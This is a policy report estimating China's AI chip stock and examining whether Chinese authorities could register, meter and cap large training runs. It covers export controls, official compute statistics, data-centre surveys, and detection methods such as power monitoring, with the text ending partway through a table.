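# What the Chinese government knows about AI compute in China, and whether it could limit it

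## The chips, how Chinese firms get them, and the agencies involved

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Chinese AI firms get it from chips they import legally, chips smuggled in against US export controls, chips made by Chinese companies, and chips in foreign data centres that they own, lease or reach over the internet. The Chinese government would have to know who holds these chips, where they are and what they are used for before it could limit the training of the most capable models, either on its own or under an agreement with another country.

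### AI accelerators and clusters

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to multiply large tables of numbers quickly, which is most of what a modern AI model does. The industry still calls these chips GPUs because many descend from graphics processors. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones: the H100, the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory, released in March 2024) and the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The H100 and H200 are part of Nvidia's Hopper generation. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Hopper chips were still the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025.

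A cluster is a large group of accelerators wired together to act as one machine. Training needs clusters because a single chip would take too long. Developers split the model and its data across thousands of chips. Each chip computes its share of a small adjustment to the model, then the chips exchange results before starting the next step, and they repeat this for weeks. If the links between chips are slow, the processors sit idle, so network speed matters nearly as much as computing speed. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, depends far less on fast links because a handful of chips can serve a request. An operator can spread these small groups of chips across many buildings.

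According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, and a comparable project in 2030 might need millions. China's biggest data centres are small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of the country's largest, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI hardware. They put its computing capacity at roughly 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee.

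### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that counting units is misleading. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Eight-bit numbers are imprecise, but good enough for much AI work. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as about 0.15 H100e, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought count as about 224,000 H100e. These figures come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by Aqib Zakaria published in the ChinaTalk newsletter in April 2026, which also counts a Huawei Ascend 910C as about 0.77 H100e.

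Converting unit sales to H100e can reverse a ranking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* lists 256,000 units sold in China by T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, and 160,000 by the American company AMD. At ChinaTalk's rates, a T-Head chip counts as 0.15 H100e and AMD's China model, the MI308X, as about 0.66. If all of AMD's units were MI308Xs, AMD supplied about 106,000 H100e and T-Head about 38,000.

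But measuring chips by peak arithmetic can greatly understate how useful the H20 is for inference, which means running a trained model. To write an answer, a model has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. If that is right, those 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to 224,000 H100s for training, would be equivalent to perhaps 1.5 million or more for inference.

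H100e figures instead overstate the H800, another chip for the Chinese market. It counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia cut its network speed, which training clusters depend on. It is also uncertain whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speed in practice. An H100e total is best read as a rough measure of how much training computation the chips could do, and it doesn't show whether they are in one place.

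### US controls from October 2022 to January 2026

The odd mixture of chips in China is mostly the result of American export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS issued the first broad restrictions on AI chips in October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded set limits on both arithmetic performance and network bandwidth, including the A100, then Nvidia's standard accelerator. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100 but slower connections to other chips. It sold them legally in China for about a year.

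In October 2023 BIS closed that route with much stricter limits on arithmetic performance. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries to hinder purchases through third parties, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. Nvidia responded this time with the H20, which Chinese firms bought in huge numbers until April 2025, when the US government imposed a licence requirement on it and sales stopped. The halt came without warning and left Chinese firms that had built their AI infrastructure around the chip exposed. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach regard the H20 as the clearest proof that Washington can quickly withdraw access it has granted.

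The US government then changed its policy, announcing on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The formal rule, issued in January 2026, required a third-party laboratory to test the chips and capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, the rule also covered AMD's MI325X and comparable chips, and exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American buyers short.

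Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expected the H200 decision to help Chinese firms make up for their shortage of training compute in the short term. By early February, though, a State Department security review was holding up licences, and Beijing had its own reservations about the purchases. Nvidia said in its annual filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and assumed no revenue from it (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). Until November 2026, all these controls applied to the physical export of chips and left Chinese firms largely free to rent chips abroad. That month BIS moved to restrict remote access, as Haslam reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (2026).

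### How much compute China has

No public register gives a total for the four stocks, so outsiders have to estimate it. Zakaria did this from the supply side, by identifying every route by which a chip could reach a Chinese user, estimating the number of chips that came through each, converting those numbers to H100e and adding them up.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) | Main evidence |
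|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation from reported cases |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports on shipments |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation from known projects |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

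The figure for legal imports is the most reliable of these figures, because the sellers are listed companies. Zakaria relied on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's reported revenue, $102.3 billion from compute products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and divides it among chip models using prices and executives' remarks to investors. Chips designed only for China are easy to assign to China, but the A100 is harder because Nvidia sold it worldwide and did not publish China's share. H20s make up about three quarters of the legal imports by number of chips and just under half when measured in H100e.

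Sources differ widely even on the best-documented channel. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 of AMD's MI308X and about 3,000 of an older AMD model across all the years it covers, while the Tom's Hardware ranking lists 160,000 AMD units. The difference would not change the national total much.

Zakaria used an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. Zakaria assumed that smugglers would mostly choose H100s and H200s, and so counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which computed the total 200,000 times, each time drawing a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range. The median was 312,000 H100e, up from 240,000 before news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.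 That one criminal case raised the estimate by 30 percent, which suggests that the method relies on very little evidence. Epoch AI's own median for smuggling through the end of 2025 is higher, at 660,000 H100e.

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic figure, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. The rest comes from many smaller makers, including T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon. Several have gone public or plan to, and a share prospectus must disclose a good deal about revenue and shipments. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, limits further growth. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

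Remote access is the largest item and, in Zakaria's words, "the mother of all uncertainties". Zakaria listed the clusters that Chinese firms are known or thought to use abroad and gave each a range. The biggest is one that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplied the result to allow for unreported projects. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, but none would answer.

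Zakaria doubts that Chinese firms can use this pool for large training runs, because communicating over long distances causes delays. That seems wrong, or at least overstated. The chips in a training run exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so it matters little that the engineers are in Beijing. A reader made much the same objection in a comment on the article and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle.

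The range for the total was calculated by adding the four lower ends and the four upper ends, so the total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates are off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a true 90 percent range would be narrower. However, the count excludes the pending H200 orders and includes chips that have burned out.

### A check from the demand side, and a newer total

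A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, which Nick Corvino had made without seeing Zakaria's. Corvino added up the computing that China's AI services would need, for uses such as chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance, and got 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55 percent of the time, which implies about 431,000 H100e installed for inference.

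To estimate training demand, Corvino started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Suspecting that Chinese labs understate their use, Corvino raised the figure by half, then scaled it up to the whole industry, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training cluster runs four months a year at 80 percent utilisation, each chip supplies about 2,336 hours, so the country would need about 128,000 H100e for training. Inference and training together would require roughly 558,000.

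The last step raises this figure to 2.8 million by dividing it by the share of chips in use. Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any given moment, and that the rest are in transit, in half-finished clusters, idle between training runs or in reserve. A share of 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

The match with Zakaria's figure is therefore weaker support than it looks. Corvino's workloads account for about a fifth of the total, and the rest follows from a utilisation rate that Corvino took from conversations and common opinion. Corvino allows that they may both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and Zakaria claims confidence only in the order of magnitude. The 128,000 may be the more useful number for anyone thinking about limits on training. If Corvino is even roughly right, the chips that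 train China's models are a small part of the stock. Corvino expects them to be the best chips, H800s and smuggled Blackwells.

Any such total also goes out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An IFP report of October 2026 gives a newer total of 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and, on the trend before the November rule, 8.8 million a year later. IFP attributes about 24 percent of Chinese AI compute to remote access and 22 percent to smuggling, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. Those shares of the 2026 total would be roughly a million H100e each, which is about the same as ChinaTalk's April estimate for remote access and more than twice its estimate for smuggled compute. Some of that difference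 surely comes from different methods rather than growth.

Outsiders also disagree about China's total data-centre capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates differ by a factor of fifteen, partly because some data-centre landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange and most sources are in Chinese.

### The Chinese agencies

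Chinese officials can conduct inspections, issue licenses and demand documents, so they do not have to rely on press reports and foreign companies' accounts. But several different bodies hold those powers.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, steers large investments and has a say in where data centres go. In 2021 it launched the National Integrated Computing Power Network to link computing centres across the country and move more data processing to the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports a draft plan for a network running on 80 percent Chinese chips, with a projected date of 2028. The National Data Administration, a newer body under the NDRC, coordinates data policy and computing infrastructure. Its head, Liu Liehong, has publicly warned local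 governments against building computing centres without order or purpose, according to MERICS.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) makes policy for the electronics industry, including chips, and licenses telecoms businesses, including commercial data centres and cloud services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees online content and data security and keeps the register of public generative AI services. It also intervenes over hardware when it sees a security issue. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied.

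The General Administration of Customs inspects goods at the border and collects import declarations. The Ministry of Commerce administers trade licensing and China's own export controls.

Provincial and city governments do much of the building and subsidising. By March 2023, intelligent computing centres (the Chinese term for data centres meant for AI) were under construction or planned in more than 30 cities. In 2018, Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up a research institute, Peng Cheng Lab. The lab and Huawei lead work on the China Computing Net, a grid meant to combine different kinds of chips at separate sites and distribute their computing power like a public utility.

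## What it takes to know about compute, to measure its use and to cap it

A government may know only the total amount of compute in its country, or it may have a register of who holds which chips and where. It may also be able to see what the chips are doing, measure how much computing a training run uses, and stop a run that exceeds a limit. These five abilities need different data, and a government can have some of them without the others.

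### A training run of 10^26 operations

A large training run shows how knowing about compute, measuring its use and capping it differ. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, the size above which a US executive order required companies to report until January 2025. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. In training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations per second is more realistic.

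10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The developer needs about 32,000 H100s to finish in 90 days, a little over 1 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country.

According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), an H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt in practice, and cooling adds between 30 and 110 percent, with 60 percent as a middle value. The cluster's 32,000 chips would draw about 32 megawatts, or 51 megawatts with cooling (42 to 67 across the range of cooling estimates). Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia could power several such clusters at once.

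### From a national total to an enforced limit

A national total is the easiest of the five to produce. Officials could compile it once a year from chip makers' sales, import declarations and data centres' reports, although China's total would almost double between counts if it followed IFP's trend from before the November rule. If the sales and reports disagreed, officials would know that somebody had misreported, but not who. A total also would not help them find a particular run. The high and low ends of ChinaTalk's range differ by the equivalent of more than 90 clusters of 32,000 chips.

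An itemised register lists each holding by owner and site. The most detailed plan for one is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It would make countries register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, giving the location, chip type, quantity, network links and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Those updates alone would be too slow, because a 90-day run could start just after one and end just before the next, so the draft also requires 14 days' notice and approval before any chips move. Inspectors would look for false entries by comparing the register with sellers' records and by visiting sites to check that the chips are there.

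Even an accurate register doesn't show whether 32,000 chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to tell the two apart using readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, though it did much worse on the hardest disguised workloads. The method also requires that the operator can't falsify the readings.

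A power meter outside the operator's control avoids that problem. During training, the chips pause about once a second to exchange results, and the site's power use dips each time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes this pattern from the power use of inference in simulated data. Officials would need readings throughout the year, because a visit in March would not show what the chips were doing in April.

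Metering is harder because it has to establish how much computing took place, and power is a poor guide to that. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, and that re-running the declared work tightens that limit considerably.

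*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a bookkeeping method called compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips do, and inspectors re-run some of the jobs to check the log, then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, about a third of the chip-hours over 90 days would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations. The log also has to be up to date. A 32,000-chip cluster performs about 1.1 × 10^24 operations a day, so inspectors who check the log monthly could miss a third of such a run.

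Capping compute requires all of this, plus someone with the authority to stop a job. The draft treaty bans training above 10^24 operations, requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and lets officials pause a run that looks dangerous. The 32,000-chip cluster would pass the upper limit in about 22 hours, so in practice officials would have to approve runs before they start.

A government could also limit compute by cruder means that don't require metering. It could cut the power to a whole facility, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats as the last resort. This works even if nobody can tell what the chips are doing. It could also limit how many chips each company may buy. Both measures would restrict inference as well as training, and neither affects a cluster that officials don't know about.

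Most of this literature deals with rival countries that don't trust each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that operators could get around monitoring devices in or beside the chips until researchers have done much more work on the devices. They expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to need little preparation. A government checking its own companies has an easier job because it can enter their buildings, demand the job logs and question the engineers. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

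### Splitting the run over several sites

The developer could also divide the 32,000 chips among several buildings. Slow links between the buildings would delay ordinary training, but with newer methods each site trains its own full copy of the model, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally.

| Sites | H100s per site | Power per site, with cooling | What an outside observer could notice |
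|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 51 MW | A large data centre, visible to satellites |
| 2 | 16,000 | 26 MW | Two large data centres, visible to satellites |
| 32 | 1,000 | 1.6 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 320 | 100 | 160 kW | Almost nothing, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26 kW | A small but unusually steady electricity load |

Satellites can no longer detect the run somewhere between the second and third rows. Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10,000 H100e, or 10 megawatts. They cite a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre in its sample above that size, but none of the four smaller ones.

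Electricity records remain useful for longer. Most businesses use far less power at night, so their average load is about half their peak, while a training cluster runs near its peak all the time. Fewer than 1 percent of the larger American buildings whose measured data Parshall examined had such a flat profile. A 16-chip cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out, but inspectors would have to visit a big factory to find one that shared the factory's meter.

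A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Over two years the same run needs only about 4,000 H100s, or half as many with 8-bit arithmetic. Parshall calculates that the two-year run with 8-bit arithmetic would take about 130 sites of 16 chips, hidden among some 235,000 American buildings large enough to conceal one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site, provided that inspectors never overlook a cluster in a building they visit. China has more heavy industry, so it presumably has more buildings that could conceal a site.

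It is uncertain how well training on thousands of tiny sites would work. Parshall's simulations suggest that splitting training across sites takes little extra computing unless there are many sites with limited memory and slow links. Under the draft treaty's memory limit, the number of 16-chip sites needed more than doubles. The real examples cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) are models with at most 10 billion parameters, small by current standards. A few dozen sites seem much more plausible than 2,000.

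Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that splitting a run makes it harder to stop as well as harder to find. Splitting also allows what they and others call compute structuring, where a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. But splitting mostly protects a run against outsiders. If a government has an accurate register that names the users, the 32 sites appear under one company, however small each one is.

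### Registering chips that firms already hold

New chips are much easier to register than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. For chips already sold, outside researchers have identified owners more often than locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent, in a search limited to large sites. About 1.1 million of the chips not traced to a company were categorised only as "China".

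Scher and colleagues would start by requiring everyone who holds more chips than the 16-chip limit to report them to their own government. Officials would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies such as Lenovo, and inspect sites where the numbers didn't match. The plan is to find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. This timetable looks optimistic, and it assumes governments have begun tracking the larger clusters beforehand.

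Small holdings take the longest to deal with. The draft would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e into a manageable number of monitored buildings. Owners could keep their chips and use them there, perhaps with subsidised electricity, or sell them to the government. The government would also buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them and use them elsewhere. Sales records are least useful for smuggled chips, so for these the draft relies on watching the resale and repair trades and on sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers.

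Location checks could reduce the number of visits. A chip answers signals from servers at known places, and the reply time sets an upper limit on its distance from them. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that secure versions of these checks were at least two years away. Software updates could add a weaker check to existing chips, but owners can refuse the updates. Beijing would also have to trust the software, and it has already summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip.

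### What is on file and what officials could ask for

Much of the information for a register already exists in companies' files. Resellers have invoices, and data centre operators know what is in their racks. A government with the legal power to demand these records could learn a great deal that no ministry has on file today, but the process takes time and gives dishonest holders a warning. The draft treaty allows 120 days for the first register, which is long enough for a 90-day run to finish.

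The government can also hold information that nobody can use. Suppose six importers brought in the 32,000 chips in forty shipments. Customs would have the import declarations, a planning office might have a record of the building project, the electricity company would have data on the load, and the internet regulator might later receive a filing for the finished model. Every record could be accurate, yet no official would know about the cluster until somebody matched the records by serial number or company registration number. The state can use this information to limit a training run only if the official who has to act can get it before the run ends.

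### Idle chips, leased clusters and shell companies

A total or register of China's chips should include idle ones, even though they do no computing and hardly show up in electricity data. If only a fifth of the chips are working at any moment, as Corvino assumed, the rest would be enough for about 70 clusters of 32,000 chips, once their owners had installed and connected them. A cap on chips held would cover idle chips from the start, while a cap on computing used would not affect them until someone switched them on. Under the draft treaty, even broken and surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

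A company that trains a model on leased chips, perhaps for only three months, would not appear in a register of chip owners. A cap on chip ownership wouldn't restrict it either, because it owns none of the chips it uses. The register needs a separate entry for the user, which the cloud company can supply because it knows who is paying. Officials also have to add up each user's leases across all providers.

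A developer could use shell companies to hide how many chips it controls, although the national total would still be correct. If the limit were 10,000 H100e per company, a developer with 32,000 chips could register 8,000 to each of four firms. Checking serial numbers would not expose this, because every chip would be at its registered location. Officials would have to find out who paid for the chips and whose engineers log in to them. The draft treaty avoids part of the problem by counting chips as one cluster if they share a site or a network that lets them work together, whoever owns them.

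## Data centre approvals, power supply and official compute totals

A developer building a 51-megawatt cluster of 32,000 H100s in China would have to deal with a planning office, energy reviewers, a state-owned grid company and the industry ministry, all of which keep records. Most of those records describe the building and its electricity supply. The chips appear mainly in surveys that owners fill in themselves.

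### From project filing to grid connection

A private company begins by filing the project with the local planning office, usually online. Regulations in force since 2017 require details of the company, the project's name, location, size and contents, the total investment, and a declaration that the project complies with industrial policy. They don't require a list of chips. If the government is paying for the project, officials must first approve a feasibility study and a design, which tend to describe the equipment in more detail.

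Some owners name their chips anyway. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centres whose owners planned to install more than 115,000 export-controlled Nvidia chips. Local officials therefore had documents that named the chips, and the public could read them too. The documents describe plans, so they don't prove that the chips arrived.

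The energy review covers more technical detail. Under the NDRC's 2023 rules, which the commission has since extended to carbon emissions, an owner must report a project's expected energy use, main equipment and efficiency before construction starts. Provincial officials handle projects that will use the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of coal or more a year. The 32,000-chip cluster would use the equivalent of about 55,000 tonnes. A project that uses less than 5 million kilowatt-hours a year needs no separate energy report, so a site with up to about 350 H100s is exempt. Servers are a data centre's main equipment, so a thorough report would describe them. But the H100 and H200 are both 700-watt chips, so a reviewer concerned with electricity has little reason to ask which one a project will use.

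Officials also influence where data centres are built. The government's 2024 action plan for greener data centres directs large new ones first to the hubs of "East Data, West Compute", the programme that moves data processing towards the west. It also discourages large new projects in any city where existing centres have filled less than half their racks. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reports Liu Liehong of the National Data Administration (NDA) as saying that the eight hubs held 80 percent of the country's AI compute in 2025. The hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so this figure only partly narrows down where the compute is.

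To get electricity, the owner applies to State Grid or China Southern Power Grid, the state companies that run nearly all of the country's network. The grid company needs to know the address, the capacity and the kind of load, but not the chip model. Its meters normally record a large customer's load every 15 minutes. That is frequent enough to spot a cluster's flat load, but far too infrequent to pick up the brief dips that reveal training.

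Efficiency rules make the electricity data more useful. The action plan set a target for average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of below 1.5 by the end of 2025. PUE is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its servers. An official who knows that a site draws 51 megawatts and has a PUE of 1.6 can work out that 32 megawatts reach the servers, enough for about 32,000 H100s or a larger number of H20s.

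### Surveys of data centres

MIIT surveys data centres once a year. For the 2024 survey, every centre with more than 100 standard racks had to be entered individually in the ministry's China Compute Platform, according to a notice to local operators from Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for about 250 H100s. A year earlier, the commission had collected its data in spreadsheets and on stamped paper forms, with separate forms for centres in use, under construction and planned (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2024).

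In spring 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA ordered a second survey, a national census of computing facilities that included direct questions about chips. The Shanghai commission's census notice (2025) lists what companies had to report, including investment, computing capacity, the share of rack space in use, design PUE, the number of chips and the percentage of them made in China. The list doesn't mention chip models, serial numbers or customers. Companies had until 22 April, five days after the notice, to submit two stamped copies and a USB stick describing their facilities as of midnight on 31 March.

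The census relies on what companies choose to report. Under the notice, each company is responsible for its own figures and can't change them after submission except in special circumstances. People will be held to account for false figures, but the notice doesn't mention inspections.

Even without a model name, officials can get a clue to the type of chip from the census figures by dividing a site's computing capacity by its number of chips. Sites usually report capacity in PFLOPS, each a thousandth of an EFLOPS. If a site reports 1,000 foreign chips and 148 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, the chips are almost certainly H20s. If it reports 1,000 foreign chips and about 2,250 PFLOPS, they are probably B200s, which nobody could legally export to China at the time. But 989 PFLOPS from 1,000 chips could mean either smuggled H100s or H800s bought legally in 2023, since the two have the same peak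 speed. The method also fails at sites that mix kinds of chip.

| Record | Who holds it | Chip number | Chip model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project filing | Local planning office | Not required, sometimes given | Not required, sometimes given |
| Energy review | Provincial reviewers, for large projects | May appear in equipment details | May appear in equipment details |
| Grid connection and meter data | State-owned grid company | Not needed | Not needed |
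| 2025 census | Local agencies, NDRC, MIIT and NDA | Required | Not among the listed items |

### Rules that favour Chinese chips

Beijing's campaign to replace foreign chips gives officials a stronger reason to find out which chips data centres have installed. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Officials would struggle to apply this rule without an inventory of each site.

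Enforcing a quota for Chinese chips also requires an inventory of the chips in each centre. In 2024 Shanghai set a goal that Chinese chips make up more than half of those in its AI computing centres by 2025, and the South China Morning Post reported in August 2025 that this had become a nationwide requirement for public computing centres. A centre's Chinese share depends heavily on whether officials count chips or computing power. A centre with equal numbers of H100s and T-Head chips would be half Chinese by number, although the H100s would supply about 87 percent of its peak computing power.

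Some local governments give data centre owners a reason to disclose their Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. To limit the discount to sites that qualify, a province needs to know which chips a site runs and how much electricity they use, and no ordinary permit provides both.

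The Information reported in November 2025 that regulators had barred ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of the biggest buyers of AI chips in China, from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. If the report is correct, Beijing can restrict which chips a single private company uses without waiting for a general law. Like the reports about state-funded centres and quotas, this one relied on unnamed sources, and it did not explain how regulators would check compliance.

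These rules probably give the state much better records of Chinese chips than of foreign ones. Operators get cheaper power by declaring Huawei chips, but may lose a subsidy or miss a quota if they declare Nvidia chips. A privately funded centre that claims no discount can avoid both kinds of check. The owners of smuggled chips therefore have the most reason to leave them out of a census, even if nobody would punish them for smuggling.

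### How officials calculate the national total

The best-known national figures come from MIIT and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* gives a 2021 total of 140 EFLOPS based on the computing in data centres, and 202 EFLOPS based on equipment sales.

CAICT explains how it calculates its worldwide figures from sales. It multiplies the number of AI servers shipped each year by the average speed of an AI server that year, adds up the past six years, and converts the result to 32-bit operations. It does the same for ordinary servers and adds supercomputers separately. Its Chinese equipment total also covers six years of shipments, so CAICT presumably calculates it the same way.

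This method doesn't require knowing who bought a server or where it is. It counts each server for an assumed working life of six years. It would probably miss a server that a broker brought in from Malaysia, because no company would report it as a sale in China. It could include smuggled chips that a Chinese manufacturer had built into its own servers, but it would count them at the average speed for that year, regardless of their real speed.

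The gap between the two totals soon widened. The next edition, 中国信息通信研究院's *中国算力发展指数白皮书(2023 年)* (2023), gives 2022 totals of 180 EFLOPS from counting data centres and 302 EFLOPS from equipment sales. So 40 percent of the computing that CAICT thought companies had bought was missing from its count of data centres. Part of the difference must be ordinary servers in offices, factories and laboratories, but it is unclear what the rest is.

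Current totals seem to come from data on data centres, since officials announce them alongside the number of racks in use. At a conference in August 2025, for example, an MIIT vice-minister said China had 788 EFLOPS of AI compute and 10.85 million racks at the end of June, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). MIIT now announces a new total every quarter, but its survey is annual, so it must either collect further reports or project from earlier figures.

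The official AI compute totals for 2024 and 2025 also use different units. MIIT put AI compute at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, out of 280 EFLOPS of computing of all kinds (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025). The NDA specifies in its annual report that the 280 EFLOPS are 32-bit operations (国家数据局, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）*, 2025). But CAICT labels the 788 EFLOPS of AI compute in June 2025 as 16-bit (中国信息通信研究院, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)*, 2025). An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16-bit AI arithmetic as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the change of unit accounts for most of the apparent ninefold growth in six months.

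The same change makes China seem to have far exceeded its own target. A 2023 government plan, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of total compute by 2025, 35 percent of it for AI. That would be about 105 EFLOPS of AI compute, but the NDA later reported 1,590. 谷 reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had already put AI compute at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, eight times MIIT's figure for that year.

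### Converting the totals to H100s

The NDA's official figure for AI compute in China is 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, and Xinhua's Chinese report on the NDA document specifies 16-bit precision. MIIT's official figure is 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), which doesn't state a precision. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that MIIT's next quarterly figure was 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177 percent from a year earlier. That implies a total of 789 EFLOPS then, almost exactly the 788 EFLOPS that CAICT labels as 16-bit, so MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS is very likely 16-bit too.

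At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 1 EFLOPS is about 1,011 H100s.

| Date of the total | Official body | EFLOPS | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | 0.80 million |
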